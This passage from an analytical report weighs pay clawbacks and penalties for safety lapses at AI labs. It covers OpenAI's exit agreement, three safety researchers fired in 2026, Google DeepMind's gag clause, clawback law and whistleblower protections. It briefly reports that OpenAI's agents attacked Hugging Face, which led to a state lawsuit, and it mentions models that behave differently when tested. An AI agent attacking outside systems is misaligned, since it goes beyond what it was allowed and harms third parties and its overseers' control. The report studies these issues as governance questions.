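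Many research decisions are much less clear. Suppose a research lead lets a new model write and run code unsupervised over a weekend because the last three models behaved well. Two experienced colleagues might disagree about whether this was reckless, and the lab will never publish the equivalent of a financial restatement to settle the question. The restatement studies provide little evidence about how a penalty would affect such decisions. They are more relevant to a narrow clause like the one on waived tests, which also depends on a record that an outsider can check.

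Even a narrow clause is likely to shift the problem to safety work it doesn't cover. Suppose an executive would lose $20 million for releasing a model before a two-week hacking test is complete. He lets the test run in full, but makes up the time by cancelling a study of whether the model behaves differently when it can tell that people are testing it. He keeps his stock because no contract mentions that study, and the lab may know less about its model than it would have without the clause.

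Labs also look a lot like the companies where Chan and colleagues found the most switching, because labs are growing extremely fast and a late release can cost their executives a great deal of money.

Outsiders can at least see a listed company's research spending, which is how the researchers spotted the cuts. A lab could watch for similar cuts by tracking how much staff time and computing power go to safety work that no penalty covers. It probably shouldn't tie pay to those numbers, because that would give people a reason to inflate them.

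The studies of listed companies mainly cover executives, so they support the middle position better than a penalty for all staff. An executive can respond to the threat of a clawback by hiring more accountants or testers, but an engineer can only take more care, work longer or keep quiet about her mistakes. The restatement data can't show which of these she would choose.

A lab could test this on a small scale by introducing a modest penalty for false sign-offs in a randomly chosen half of its teams and having outsiders audit 200 tests in each half. If the auditors found 20 false sign-offs in the teams without the penalty and 8 in the teams with it, chance alone would produce a gap that big only about 2% of the time. The auditors would have to choose the tests themselves, since engineers under the penalty might report fewer of their mistakes.

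## Discretionary terms and dismissals at AI labs

Company boards have mostly been lenient with executives, but staff at AI labs have reason to worry about being punished too readily. If a lab could cancel stock for "unsafe conduct", its managers might use that power against employees who criticise the lab's safety practices.

OpenAI once reserved the right to take back departing employees' vested equity, and American labs can usually dismiss an employee and keep any unvested stock. How companies have handled these powers is some guide to how they would handle clawbacks and penalties tied to safety conduct.

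### OpenAI's exit agreement

On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox (2024) reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticising the company for life and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI's separation letter told departing employees to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested units. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's also contained the lifelong ban. OpenAI gave some of them only seven days to sign, according to Vox's second report, published on 22 May. Companies often pay extra for a former employee's silence, for example through severance, but OpenAI offered only equity that these people had already earned.

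The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity went further, with several passages giving OpenAI almost unlimited authority to take equity back from former employees or stop them from selling it. The power to block sales might have been enough of a threat on its own, because OpenAI was private and staff depended largely on tender offers, or company-arranged sales, to sell their shares. Someone excluded from those sales could own $2 million of stock and be unable to spend any of it.

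Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company in future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. Vox's sources understood this as a change of policy. When Vox asked whether it was, a spokesperson said, "This statement reflects reality." Altman then admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about it.

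Documents soon cast doubt on Altman's apology. Vox reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the clawback provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that spelled out the clawback threat. Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) reports that Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation documents.

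Altman's signature on a long legal document is weak evidence that he had read the clause or knew how staff used it when people left. But his ignorance would not be reassuring, because it would mean that OpenAI could threaten its employees' savings for five years without its chief executive noticing.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Bay Area, it also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from it, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

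### Why an unused threat still works

No former employee is publicly known to have lost vested equity under the exit agreement. If OpenAI's statement is right, even Kokotajlo kept the equity he thought he had given up. But an employee deciding whether to sign in 2023 couldn't have known that.

Suppose a departing employee had $2 million of vested equity and saw a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel it if she refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Refusing would cost her $100,000 on average, while signing would matter only if she later wanted to criticise the company, so most people would sign. OpenAI also had no trouble detecting refusals, a common problem with penalties, because it always knew who had signed.

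Executives at listed companies can see that boards rarely claw back pay. OpenAI's staff had much less chance to find out that the company wasn't cancelling anyone's equity, because people who had signed the agreement couldn't talk about it, and this secrecy helped keep the threat believable.

The size of the effect is unknown because nobody can count the criticisms that former staff decided not to publish. Even after OpenAI released people from non-disparagement clauses, outsiders couldn't easily check how many were free to speak, because someone with a mutual clause might still have had to keep it secret.

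The exit agreement shows that a lab may use broad power over equity to protect its reputation. It is poor evidence about a penalty for skipping tests, because it was unrelated to how safely anyone had worked.

### What staff asked for

Two weeks later, 13 people, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

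The letter, which VentureBeat printed in full, argued that staff were among the few people who could hold labs to account while governments barely oversaw them. Whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many dangerous things a lab could do were legal.

The signatories wanted four promises from AI companies:

- The company won't make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
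- It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It won't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Platformer complained that the signatories called the company reckless without giving many details. In *The Open Letter*, CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, expressed disappointment that they wrote about legal agreements instead of dangers such as misinformation and loss of control over AI. These would be reasonable complaints about a warning, but the signatories were mainly asking for the freedom to give one, and people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly include the details.

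None of the four promises would protect an engineer who forged a safety test, so a lab could accept them all and still penalise unsafe work. But the first promise covers only vested benefits, and most of a recent recruit's stock is unvested. A lab could keep that promise and still use a malus term to cancel a critic's unvested shares.

The third promise depends on what counts as a trade secret, and OpenAI's next big dispute with its safety staff was partly about that.

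### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Korbak became the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate the attack. Balesni wanted labs to preserve the "chain of thought", the notes a model writes as it works through a problem, because people can read them to catch misbehaviour. Wang had coined the word "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up.

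In September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the site's source. Security staff called three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

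Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help read the logs from the Hugging Face attack. A week later, OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

OpenAI says an investigation found that three researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, it said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns and promised to keep forgiving good-faith mistakes. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three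 had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers say these reasons were a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

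Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, but he says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed any company secrets.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, which it had once let her access for recruiting. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the information, but it hasn't said what.

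All three deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

### Weighing the two accounts

OpenAI had good reason to guard the design of its models. Anthropic recently agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with them. Free Press Journal reports that police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meetings. Disappearing messages hinder investigators because they erase evidence.

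Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone. They also make it much harder for Korbak to prove that he leaked nothing. If OpenAI had clearly banned Signal for this work, it could have punished him for using it without having to prove a leak. OpenAI's spokeswoman said that Signal wasn't approved but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. The researchers say OpenAI was making up its procedures during the Hugging Face investigation.

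However, the researchers had been challenging management over outsiders' access. Korbak had said internally that METR might not get enough access, while a vice president wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. This disagreement gives OpenAI a possible motive for dismissing them, though people who argue for sharing more with outsiders may also be more likely to share too much.

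OpenAI has also been accused of punishing an employee for raising security concerns. In April 2024 it fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, Silicon reported in *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document, with three outside researchers. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* reports that he also says he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. He says OpenAI told him that without the memo he would have been warned instead of fired.

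The newsletter writer Zvi says most outsiders who discussed the 2026 firings believed the researchers. Their belief is weak evidence, because they hadn't seen the files either. Zvi also accepts that OpenAI may have legal, ethical and practical reasons to say so little.

Those reasons could explain why the public has no details. They are much less good at explaining why Korbak has none. OpenAI could have handed him a confidential page listing what he did and which rule it broke. He says it put nothing in writing, and its statement of 9 October doesn't dispute this. (A company worried about being sued may prefer to write as little as possible.)

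Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the explanation for the dismissals was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The public evidence is consistent with an honest investigation, a bad one or retaliation.

The effect on colleagues depends only partly on which version is true. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but at least some people have probably become more careful. An engineer who sees three colleagues leave and doesn't know which rule they broke can't tell which of her own messages are safe to send.

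### What happened to their equity

The published accounts of the firings don't mention equity, but the researchers probably lost whatever was unvested. Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI after leading a 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, so they can't have been there long. If someone received OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year in equity through a four-year grant and had to leave after the first year, $4.5 million would be unvested.

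OpenAI employees' vested stock should be safer, because the company said in 2024 that it would never take vested equity away. But the terms of its newer RSUs aren't public.

No complaint, court finding or settlement involving the three seems to have become public by late November 2026. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks, not the firings, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it is cooperating. Any further company records the state obtains might show how managers treated the people who investigated the hack, but the suit may not settle anything about the firings.

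For now, labs alone seem to decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

The case illustrates a difficulty in drafting safety penalties. Guarding secrets is itself a safety duty, because a stolen model could do enormous harm. A log can show who copied a file, but not whether a message to an auditor was a leak or part of the job. If OpenAI had been able to cancel stock for "mishandling sensitive information", it could have done so for the same disputed reasons and with as little detail.

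### A lifetime ban at Google DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's British contracts contained a ban on criticism much like OpenAI's, though the company never publicly threatened to take back anyone's stock. On 21 October 2026, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's military work. She said her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

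On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a former senior research scientist, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said it made no exception for protected disclosures, the reports that British law allows workers to make in the public interest. He had formally complained about it in September and says nothing changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

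Current employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". They wanted Google to remove the clause so they could warn the public about the risks of AI.

On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Four days later, a spokesperson said Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban ends when they leave. Existing contracts stayed the same. Google says that it has always encouraged open discussion of safety and that staff can take concerns to senior leaders through internal channels.

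The change helps new hires, who know the least about Google DeepMind. A researcher who joined in 2020 knows far more about its models, but she has only an executive's word that Google won't enforce her contract, and a later executive could decide to enforce it. Google may have started with new hires because rewriting a template is quicker and easier than amending hundreds of signed contracts. But releasing people from a promise takes much less negotiation than asking them for a new one, and OpenAI released most of its former staff within a week of the Vox report.

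NDTV reports that one employee doubted the clause was enforceable and thought its purpose must be to "intimidate people". The clause didn't stop Liguori or Kirsch, and neither is publicly known to have faced any action from Google. But both had already resigned over strong objections to Google's work. Someone with milder concerns and a career to protect might have kept quiet, even without any stock at stake.

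### Narrowing a lab's discretion

In all of these disputes, the company decided what its own rules meant. Google could have treated a mild remark on a podcast as criticism and, if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI treated messages to an auditor it had invited in as grounds for dismissal. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could, for example, name METR as an approved contact, list the subjects staff may discuss and require them to use the company's chat system. Korbak would then have known in advance whether he could be dismissed for sending a Signal message.

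Written reasons would take little effort to provide. Suppose a lab wrote to an employee, "On 3 September you sent METR a diagram of our new model, which section 4 of the security policy forbids." She could reply that the diagram was already public, or that her manager had approved it. The lab would also find it harder to change its explanation later.

Someone other than management should hear her reply. The outside panel proposed for executives could do this if the lab trusted it with confidential material. The fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and its safety committees, but the company's research leaders gave the public answer. The panel could publish how many cases it heard and how it decided them without naming anyone.

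These protections would be nearly useless if they covered only malus. A manager who couldn't persuade the panel to cancel $200,000 of an engineer's stock could fire her instead, and she might lose $4.5 million. The lab would have to apply the same rules to stock that an employee loses when fired for misconduct, perhaps by freezing it until the panel had decided. Managers could still fire people they no longer trusted, but they couldn't take the stock without proving a violation.

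Staff can currently lose all their unvested compensation without written grounds or an outside hearing, so supporters of pay penalties can argue that a carefully written penalty scheme could make a researcher's pay safer. But a lab could introduce such hearings without adding new penalties.

Removing all discretion would be a mistake, because nobody can list every dangerous thing that an AI researcher might do. Without discretion, Transocean's directors couldn't have cut executives' safety bonuses after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. A sensible compromise is to let the lab's managers reduce a penalty on their own but require the panel's agreement to impose one that no written rule covers. The panel would still need to watch for managers who reduce penalties for their friends.

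### The cases nobody hears about

Two of these three public disputes involve the same company. The firings are the only case where a lab punished people for specific conduct, and outsiders still don't know what that conduct was. Neither the exit agreement nor the contract clause penalized unsafe work.

Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose AI labs fire 100 people for security breaches, 90 of them fairly and ten unfairly. Someone who did leak a secret will usually prefer to leave quietly, so perhaps one of the 90 fair cases reaches the press. If half of the unfair cases do too, the public hears about six firings, five of them unfair, and the labs look terrible even though 90% of their firings were fair.

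Public reports could also understate how many firings are unfair. If all ten people who were fired unfairly accepted settlements that required their silence, the public would hear only about the one fair firing. OpenAI's exit agreement stayed out of the news for about five years partly because the people who signed it couldn't mention it.

Of the three cases, the exit agreement has the strongest evidence, because the documents leaked and OpenAI admitted what they contained. A leading lab wrote such a term and left it in place for years, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's good intentions when drafting a new one. The case doesn't show how often managers at OpenAI, or at any other lab, abuse their discretion.

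Labs could provide better evidence without revealing secrets. Each year they could publish how many people they dismissed for misconduct, how many of those people received written reasons, how much unvested stock they lost, and how many had raised a safety concern in the previous twelve months. If 2% of all staff had raised a concern but 20% of those dismissed had, the board would have good reason to investigate.

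## What the law lets a lab take back

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco signs off on a safety test she never ran, and her lab wants to take $1 million from her. If the money is in unvested stock, the lab can probably cancel it, if her grant allows that. Recovering a cash bonus she received last January would be much harder, because California employers generally can't take back wages. Vested stock falls in between, and the answer may depend on which state's law applies.

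OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, where courts are much more willing than California's to enforce a harsh pay agreement. A stock agreement can specify that Delaware law governs it, although incorporating in Delaware doesn't by itself put a company's employment contracts under Delaware law. We assume the researcher's agreement specifies Delaware law.

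No AI lab is publicly known to have tested a safety penalty in court. The closest cases involve a stockbroker, six financiers and the manager of a car-parts plant.

### Unvested stock

The main California case is *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2009. David Schachter, a stockbroker, had chosen to take 5% of his pay in company shares at a 25% discount. If he resigned or lost his job for cause within two years, he would forfeit the shares and the pay he had given up for them. He resigned early and sued under California law, which requires employers to promptly pay departing staff everything they have earned. The court ruled that he hadn't earned the shares, because the plan required two years' service to earn them.

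A lab could add a second condition to its grants, requiring that the employee has not knowingly falsified a safety record. If the researcher doesn't meet it, she hasn't earned the next $1 million of shares, and the lab owes her nothing for them.

Applying the ruling to a malus term would extend it a little, because Schachter had left his job and a malus term would apply to a current employee. But the court also noted that an employer who can dismiss people at will can generally impose lesser discipline, and can change the terms of future work. The lab could therefore put the condition in next year's grants. Adding it to a grant an employee already holds, without her agreement, might be a breach of contract.

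Whether a lab can cancel a deferred bonus is less certain. The court distinguished Schachter's shares, which encouraged him to stay, from holiday pay, which rewards work already done and which a California employer can't cancel. A bank-style scheme that holds back last year's bonus for three years also pays for finished work, so the researcher could argue it's more like holiday pay. The lab would reply that she doesn't earn the bonus until the three years are up. The lab would probably win, because the court used the plan's terms to decide when Schachter had earned his pay.

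The lab also needs a genuine reason for the firing. Under state guidance that the court cited, an employee dismissed without valid cause may be able to recover at least a pro-rata share of a bonus she was still working towards. If the lab fired the researcher on a pretext eleven months into a year that would have earned her a $1 million bonus, that share would be about $917,000. The guidance concerns bonuses, and a court might treat stock differently.

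### A penalty or a condition

Delaware law is more favorable to the lab. In *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), six partners left a financial firm and joined competitors within a year. The firm withheld payments ranging from just under $100,000 to more than $5 million because the partnership agreement made them conditional on not competing. A lower court found the condition unreasonable, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and held that courts should enforce such terms unless they are grossly unfair, the firm acts in bad faith, or there is some other extraordinary circumstance.

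Much depends on the agreement's wording. A lab could require a researcher to pay $1 million if she forges a test, or agree to deliver $1 million of shares only if she hasn't forged one. She loses the same amount either way, but a court may treat the first version as a penalty for breach and ask whether $1 million is reasonable given what the lab lost, which may be almost nothing if the untested model did no harm. The second version sets a condition she must meet before the lab owes her the shares, and the Delaware court refused to review a condition like that for reasonableness.

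The Cantor Fitzgerald case is weaker support for letting a lab alone decide whether someone has committed a safety breach. The firm's agreement gave its managing partner "sole and absolute discretion", exercised in good faith, to decide whether a former partner had broken certain obligations, including a ban on disparaging the firm to the media. But the court's reasoning concerned a separate condition about joining a competitor, which is much easier for an outsider to check.

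### Vested stock

Later in 2024, in *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, the Delaware Supreme Court considered stock that an employee had already received and sold. The employee, a plant manager in Florida with a salary of $109,000, had agreed to hand back his shares or the money from selling them if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He joined one in 2021, and LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

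In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2025), the Seventh Circuit ruled that LKQ could enforce a term requiring Rutledge, a former employee, to repay money from his company stock because he went to work for a competitor. The Delaware Supreme Court had held that it made no difference that he already had the money. The Seventh Circuit had earlier rejected LKQ's ordinary non-compete agreement under Illinois law, so LKQ couldn't stop him from working for the competitor.

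A lab could also take back all of a researcher's equity and still hold her to her side of the agreement. Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Consideration for Restrictive Covenants Is Determined* describes the case of Doorly, who set up a competing company while working for North American Fire. His employer fired him for cause, and he forfeited all his equity units, vested and unvested. A lower court decided that his other promises no longer bound him, because the units were all he had received in return for them. According to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Automatic Forfeiture Provision Does Not Invalidate Contract* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the question turned on what each side promised when they signed.

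Under Delaware law, the lab has a good chance of recovering $1 million of vested shares if her agreement allows it. She would have two unsettled arguments. First, the Delaware rule assumes that an employee chooses to leave and compete, knowing what it will cost, and a researcher who denies forging anything has made no such choice. Second, the Delaware Supreme Court left open whether it would review a clawback so long and harsh that it gives an unsophisticated employee no real choice.

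By contrast, California has barred employers since 1937 from taking back any part of the wages they have already paid an employee (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 221*, 2024). The California Supreme Court treated Schachter's restricted shares as wages, and an employee can't sign away this protection. Once the researcher has met every condition for her shares, a clawback looks a lot like taking back wages.

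Stock options may be easier to claw back. In *IBM v. Bajorek* (1999), a federal appeals court decided that stock options weren't wages under California law and let IBM pursue a former employee for his option gains. That decision is older than *Schachter* and doesn't bind California's own courts. If it still holds, an early Anthropic employee with options could be more exposed to a clawback than a recent recruit with RSUs.

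### Whose law applies

The researcher's agreement names Delaware law, but she may be able to avoid it. Under section 925 of California's Labor Code, an employer can't make someone who lives and works in California give up the protection of California law as a condition of employment, and she can ask a court to void such a clause. The lab might reply that the stock was optional, not a condition of her job, but that argument is less convincing when stock is most of her pay.

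California Labor Code section 925 has an exception for employees whose own lawyer helped negotiate the choice-of-law clause. In *NuVasive v. Miles* (2018), a Delaware court relied on that exception to apply Delaware law to an executive's non-compete agreement. Executives often have a lawyer for these negotiations and ordinary researchers seldom do, so a clawback of vested stock is probably easier to enforce if the scheme covers only executives. A California court might still refuse to let Delaware law override the state's wage rules, even for a chief executive.

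The two states' laws differ most on people who join a competitor. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), California's Supreme Court applied that section against a company that had stopped a retired employee's pension because he joined a competitor. The Cantor Fitzgerald partners would probably have won under that rule.

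A penalty for forging a test shouldn't violate section 16600, because the researcher owes it wherever they work next. The lab could lose that defence if it waived the penalty for everyone who stayed and enforced it only against people who left for a competitor.

### A cash bonus already paid

Suppose the lab paid the researcher a $1 million bonus in January and discovers the forged test in June. It can't simply keep her salary until she has repaid the money. The California Department of Industrial Relations (1999) wrote in an opinion letter that an employer who wins a judgment against an employee must use the same court procedure as any other creditor to collect it from the employee's wages. Her written consent may not be enough. The department cites *Barnhill v. Sanders* (1981), in which an employer unlawfully took a lump sum from a final pay cheque to settle a debt, although the employee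 had authorised it in writing.

The lab could sue for the bonus, but if she had earned it, section 221 gives her a strong defence. Shouse Law Group's *Labor Code 221* lists an exception for losses that an employee causes through dishonesty, a wilful act or gross negligence. Forging a signature is dishonest, but the exception covers the employer's losses, and the lab may struggle to show that a skipped test cost it anything close to $1 million.

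The lab would have a better argument for recovering the bonus if it was specifically for completing the test. The employee never completed the test, so she arguably never earned the money. A general annual bonus based on the lab's growth would be much harder to recover this way.

The lab could also pay the bonus as an advance. In *Steinhebel v. Los Angeles Times* (2005), a California court let a newspaper pay its sales staff commissions early and take them back if the subscriber cancelled within 28 days, because the staff hadn't yet earned them. A lab could pay $1 million in January on the condition that the researcher earns it only after a clean audit in December. Courts haven't settled whether this would work for such a large sum and such a long wait. Keeping the money until December would be safer for the lab, though worse for the researcher.

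Legislators could remove much of the doubt by passing a law that requires or empowers labs to recover pay over a safety test, because California lets employers deduct pay when a state or federal law does so. A listed company recovering an executive's bonus under Rule 10D-1 can cite a federal requirement, but no known law orders a lab to recover pay over a safety test.

### Repayment on leaving

A newer California law, AB 692, restricts contracts that make people pay when they leave a job. It originally applied to contracts signed from January 2026. In September 2026 California made it inoperative for all of 2026, according to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), and it now covers contracts signed from 1 January 2027.

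Under this law, an employer can't make a worker repay a debt, or impose a penalty or cost on her, because her employment ends. Debt includes personal property, which could well cover shares. So a term requiring a worker to pay $1 million if she is dismissed for a safety breach would probably be illegal. A term that requires repayment when an outside panel finds a forged test, whether or not she keeps her job, doesn't seem to fall under the ban, although section 221 could still block it. The law probably doesn't stop a lab from cancelling a worker's unvested stock when she leaves, since she never owned it and has nothing to repay. Courts haven't yet ruled on any of this.

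The law makes an exception for bonuses that aren't tied to specific job performance. The lab has to put the repayment terms in a separate agreement, give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, and let her choose to receive the money at the end of the repayment period instead of upfront. That period can last at most two years, and the amount she would owe has to shrink in proportion to the time that has passed. If the lab paid a researcher a $1 million retention bonus with a two-year repayment period and fired her for misconduct after eighteen months, it could recover $250,000.

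The version in GovBuddy's *AB 692* (2025) allowed this exception only for bonuses at the start of a job. The 2026 amendment dropped that limit, so a lab can now also use the exception for a bonus meant to keep an existing employee. If a lab breaks the law, the worker can sue for actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

In *California's TRAP Reset*, Rosenquist notes that it's unclear what happens to a contract signed in 2026 and amended in 2027. This could matter at labs, which may revise stock agreements as they grow or prepare to go public. She also warns employers that staff may challenge 2026 agreements under other laws.

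### Penalties for reporting

A lab breaks the law if it uses even a valid clause to punish certain kinds of reporting. Suppose the researcher did run the test, told the authorities that her lab had hidden the result, and then lost $1 million of unvested stock for "mishandling information". Whether the law protects her depends on what she reported, to whom, and in which country.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding anyone who wants to tell the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. A company can break the rule by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody stays silent because of the threat. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee the statement had kept from reporting. The SEC has also applied the rule to private companies.

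In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under this rule. They said its agreements had required staff to get the company's permission before sharing confidential information with federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. The complaint went beyond the public dispute over vested equity because it covered reports to the government as well as public criticism. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

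The rule's weakness is that a dangerous model doesn't necessarily violate securities law, although lying to investors about how the lab tested it might. A publicly listed lab has to make regular disclosures to investors, which may give its staff more reason to report false safety claims to the SEC.

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the most powerful models, but only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include a member of the testing team, but probably not a billing engineer who overhears something alarming.

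An employee can report a violation of SB 53, which might include a large lab breaking its own published safety framework. She can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. She doesn't have to be right, but she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports.

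The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague who is also covered by the law and has the power to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. If she sues, she must show that her report contributed to the loss of her stock. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have cancelled the stock anyway. A lab with written reasons and a test log could do this much more easily than one that gave its reasons only in a meeting.

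California's general whistleblower law still protects staff not covered by SB 53 when they report suspected illegal acts to the government or a manager. The general law doesn't help much when a lab does something dangerous but legal. The Information reports that AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets.

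Britain's protection is broader in some ways. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act voids any agreement with an employer to the extent that it stops a worker making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that she is acting in the public interest and that the information tends to show, for example, a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. She can usually go to her employer or an appropriate regulator, but going to a newspaper is protected only under stricter conditions. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism therefore couldn't stop a London researcher from making a protected report about a dangerous model. Section 43J wouldn't help her if she only called Google's military work immoral on a podcast.

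The United States has no federal equivalent for AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or substantial dangers to public safety, even if the danger breaks no law. They could report to the government or inside the company, and no employment agreement could waive their rights. The bill isn't known to have passed either chamber.

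Congress could also weaken California's protections by overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a freeze on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, but a federal statute could override its whistleblower protections. Section 221 would probably survive a statute aimed at AI laws, because it protects the wages of ordinary employees across California.

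## Effects on recruitment and retention

Even if a penalty on pay is legal, a lab still has to persuade people to work under it. Opponents expect that to be expensive and worry that some of the best people will refuse. Supporters reply that researchers who never forge tests have little to fear from a penalty for forging them. Both could be right, because they often have different penalties in mind.

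### The price of a worse term

Economists use the term "compensating differential" for the extra pay people want for accepting a worse job. Night shifts often pay more than day shifts for this reason. The risk of losing pay unfairly also makes a job worse, so a lab that creates this risk should expect recruits to ask for more money.

If a researcher has $5 million of unvested stock and sees a 3% chance each year that her lab will unfairly cancel all of it, she expects to lose an average of $150,000 a year. Even if she doesn't mind risk, she needs to be paid that much more than she would be at a rival lab without the threat.

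Most people are averse to risk. If she has $6 million in total, including the stock, she would need about $290,000 a year to offset the penalty, on the earlier assumption that equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. A colleague with $50 million and the same $5 million at stake would need about $158,000. The penalty is therefore most expensive to offset for people whose unvested stock is nearly all they own, as is true of many recent recruits.

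The lab recovers some of the $290,000 it pays the researcher. If it cancels 3% of such grants each year, it recovers an average of $150,000 per researcher, so its net cost is $140,000. But if the researcher overestimates the cancellation rate and the true rate is one in a thousand, the lab recovers $5,000 a year and its net cost is $285,000.

A lab can therefore save a lot of money by earning researchers' trust. If written rules and an outside panel brought her estimate down from 3% to 0.5%, she would need only about $53,000. For 500 researchers like her, the lab would save nearly $120 million a year, more than enough to fund the panel.

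### Experiments with bonuses and penalties

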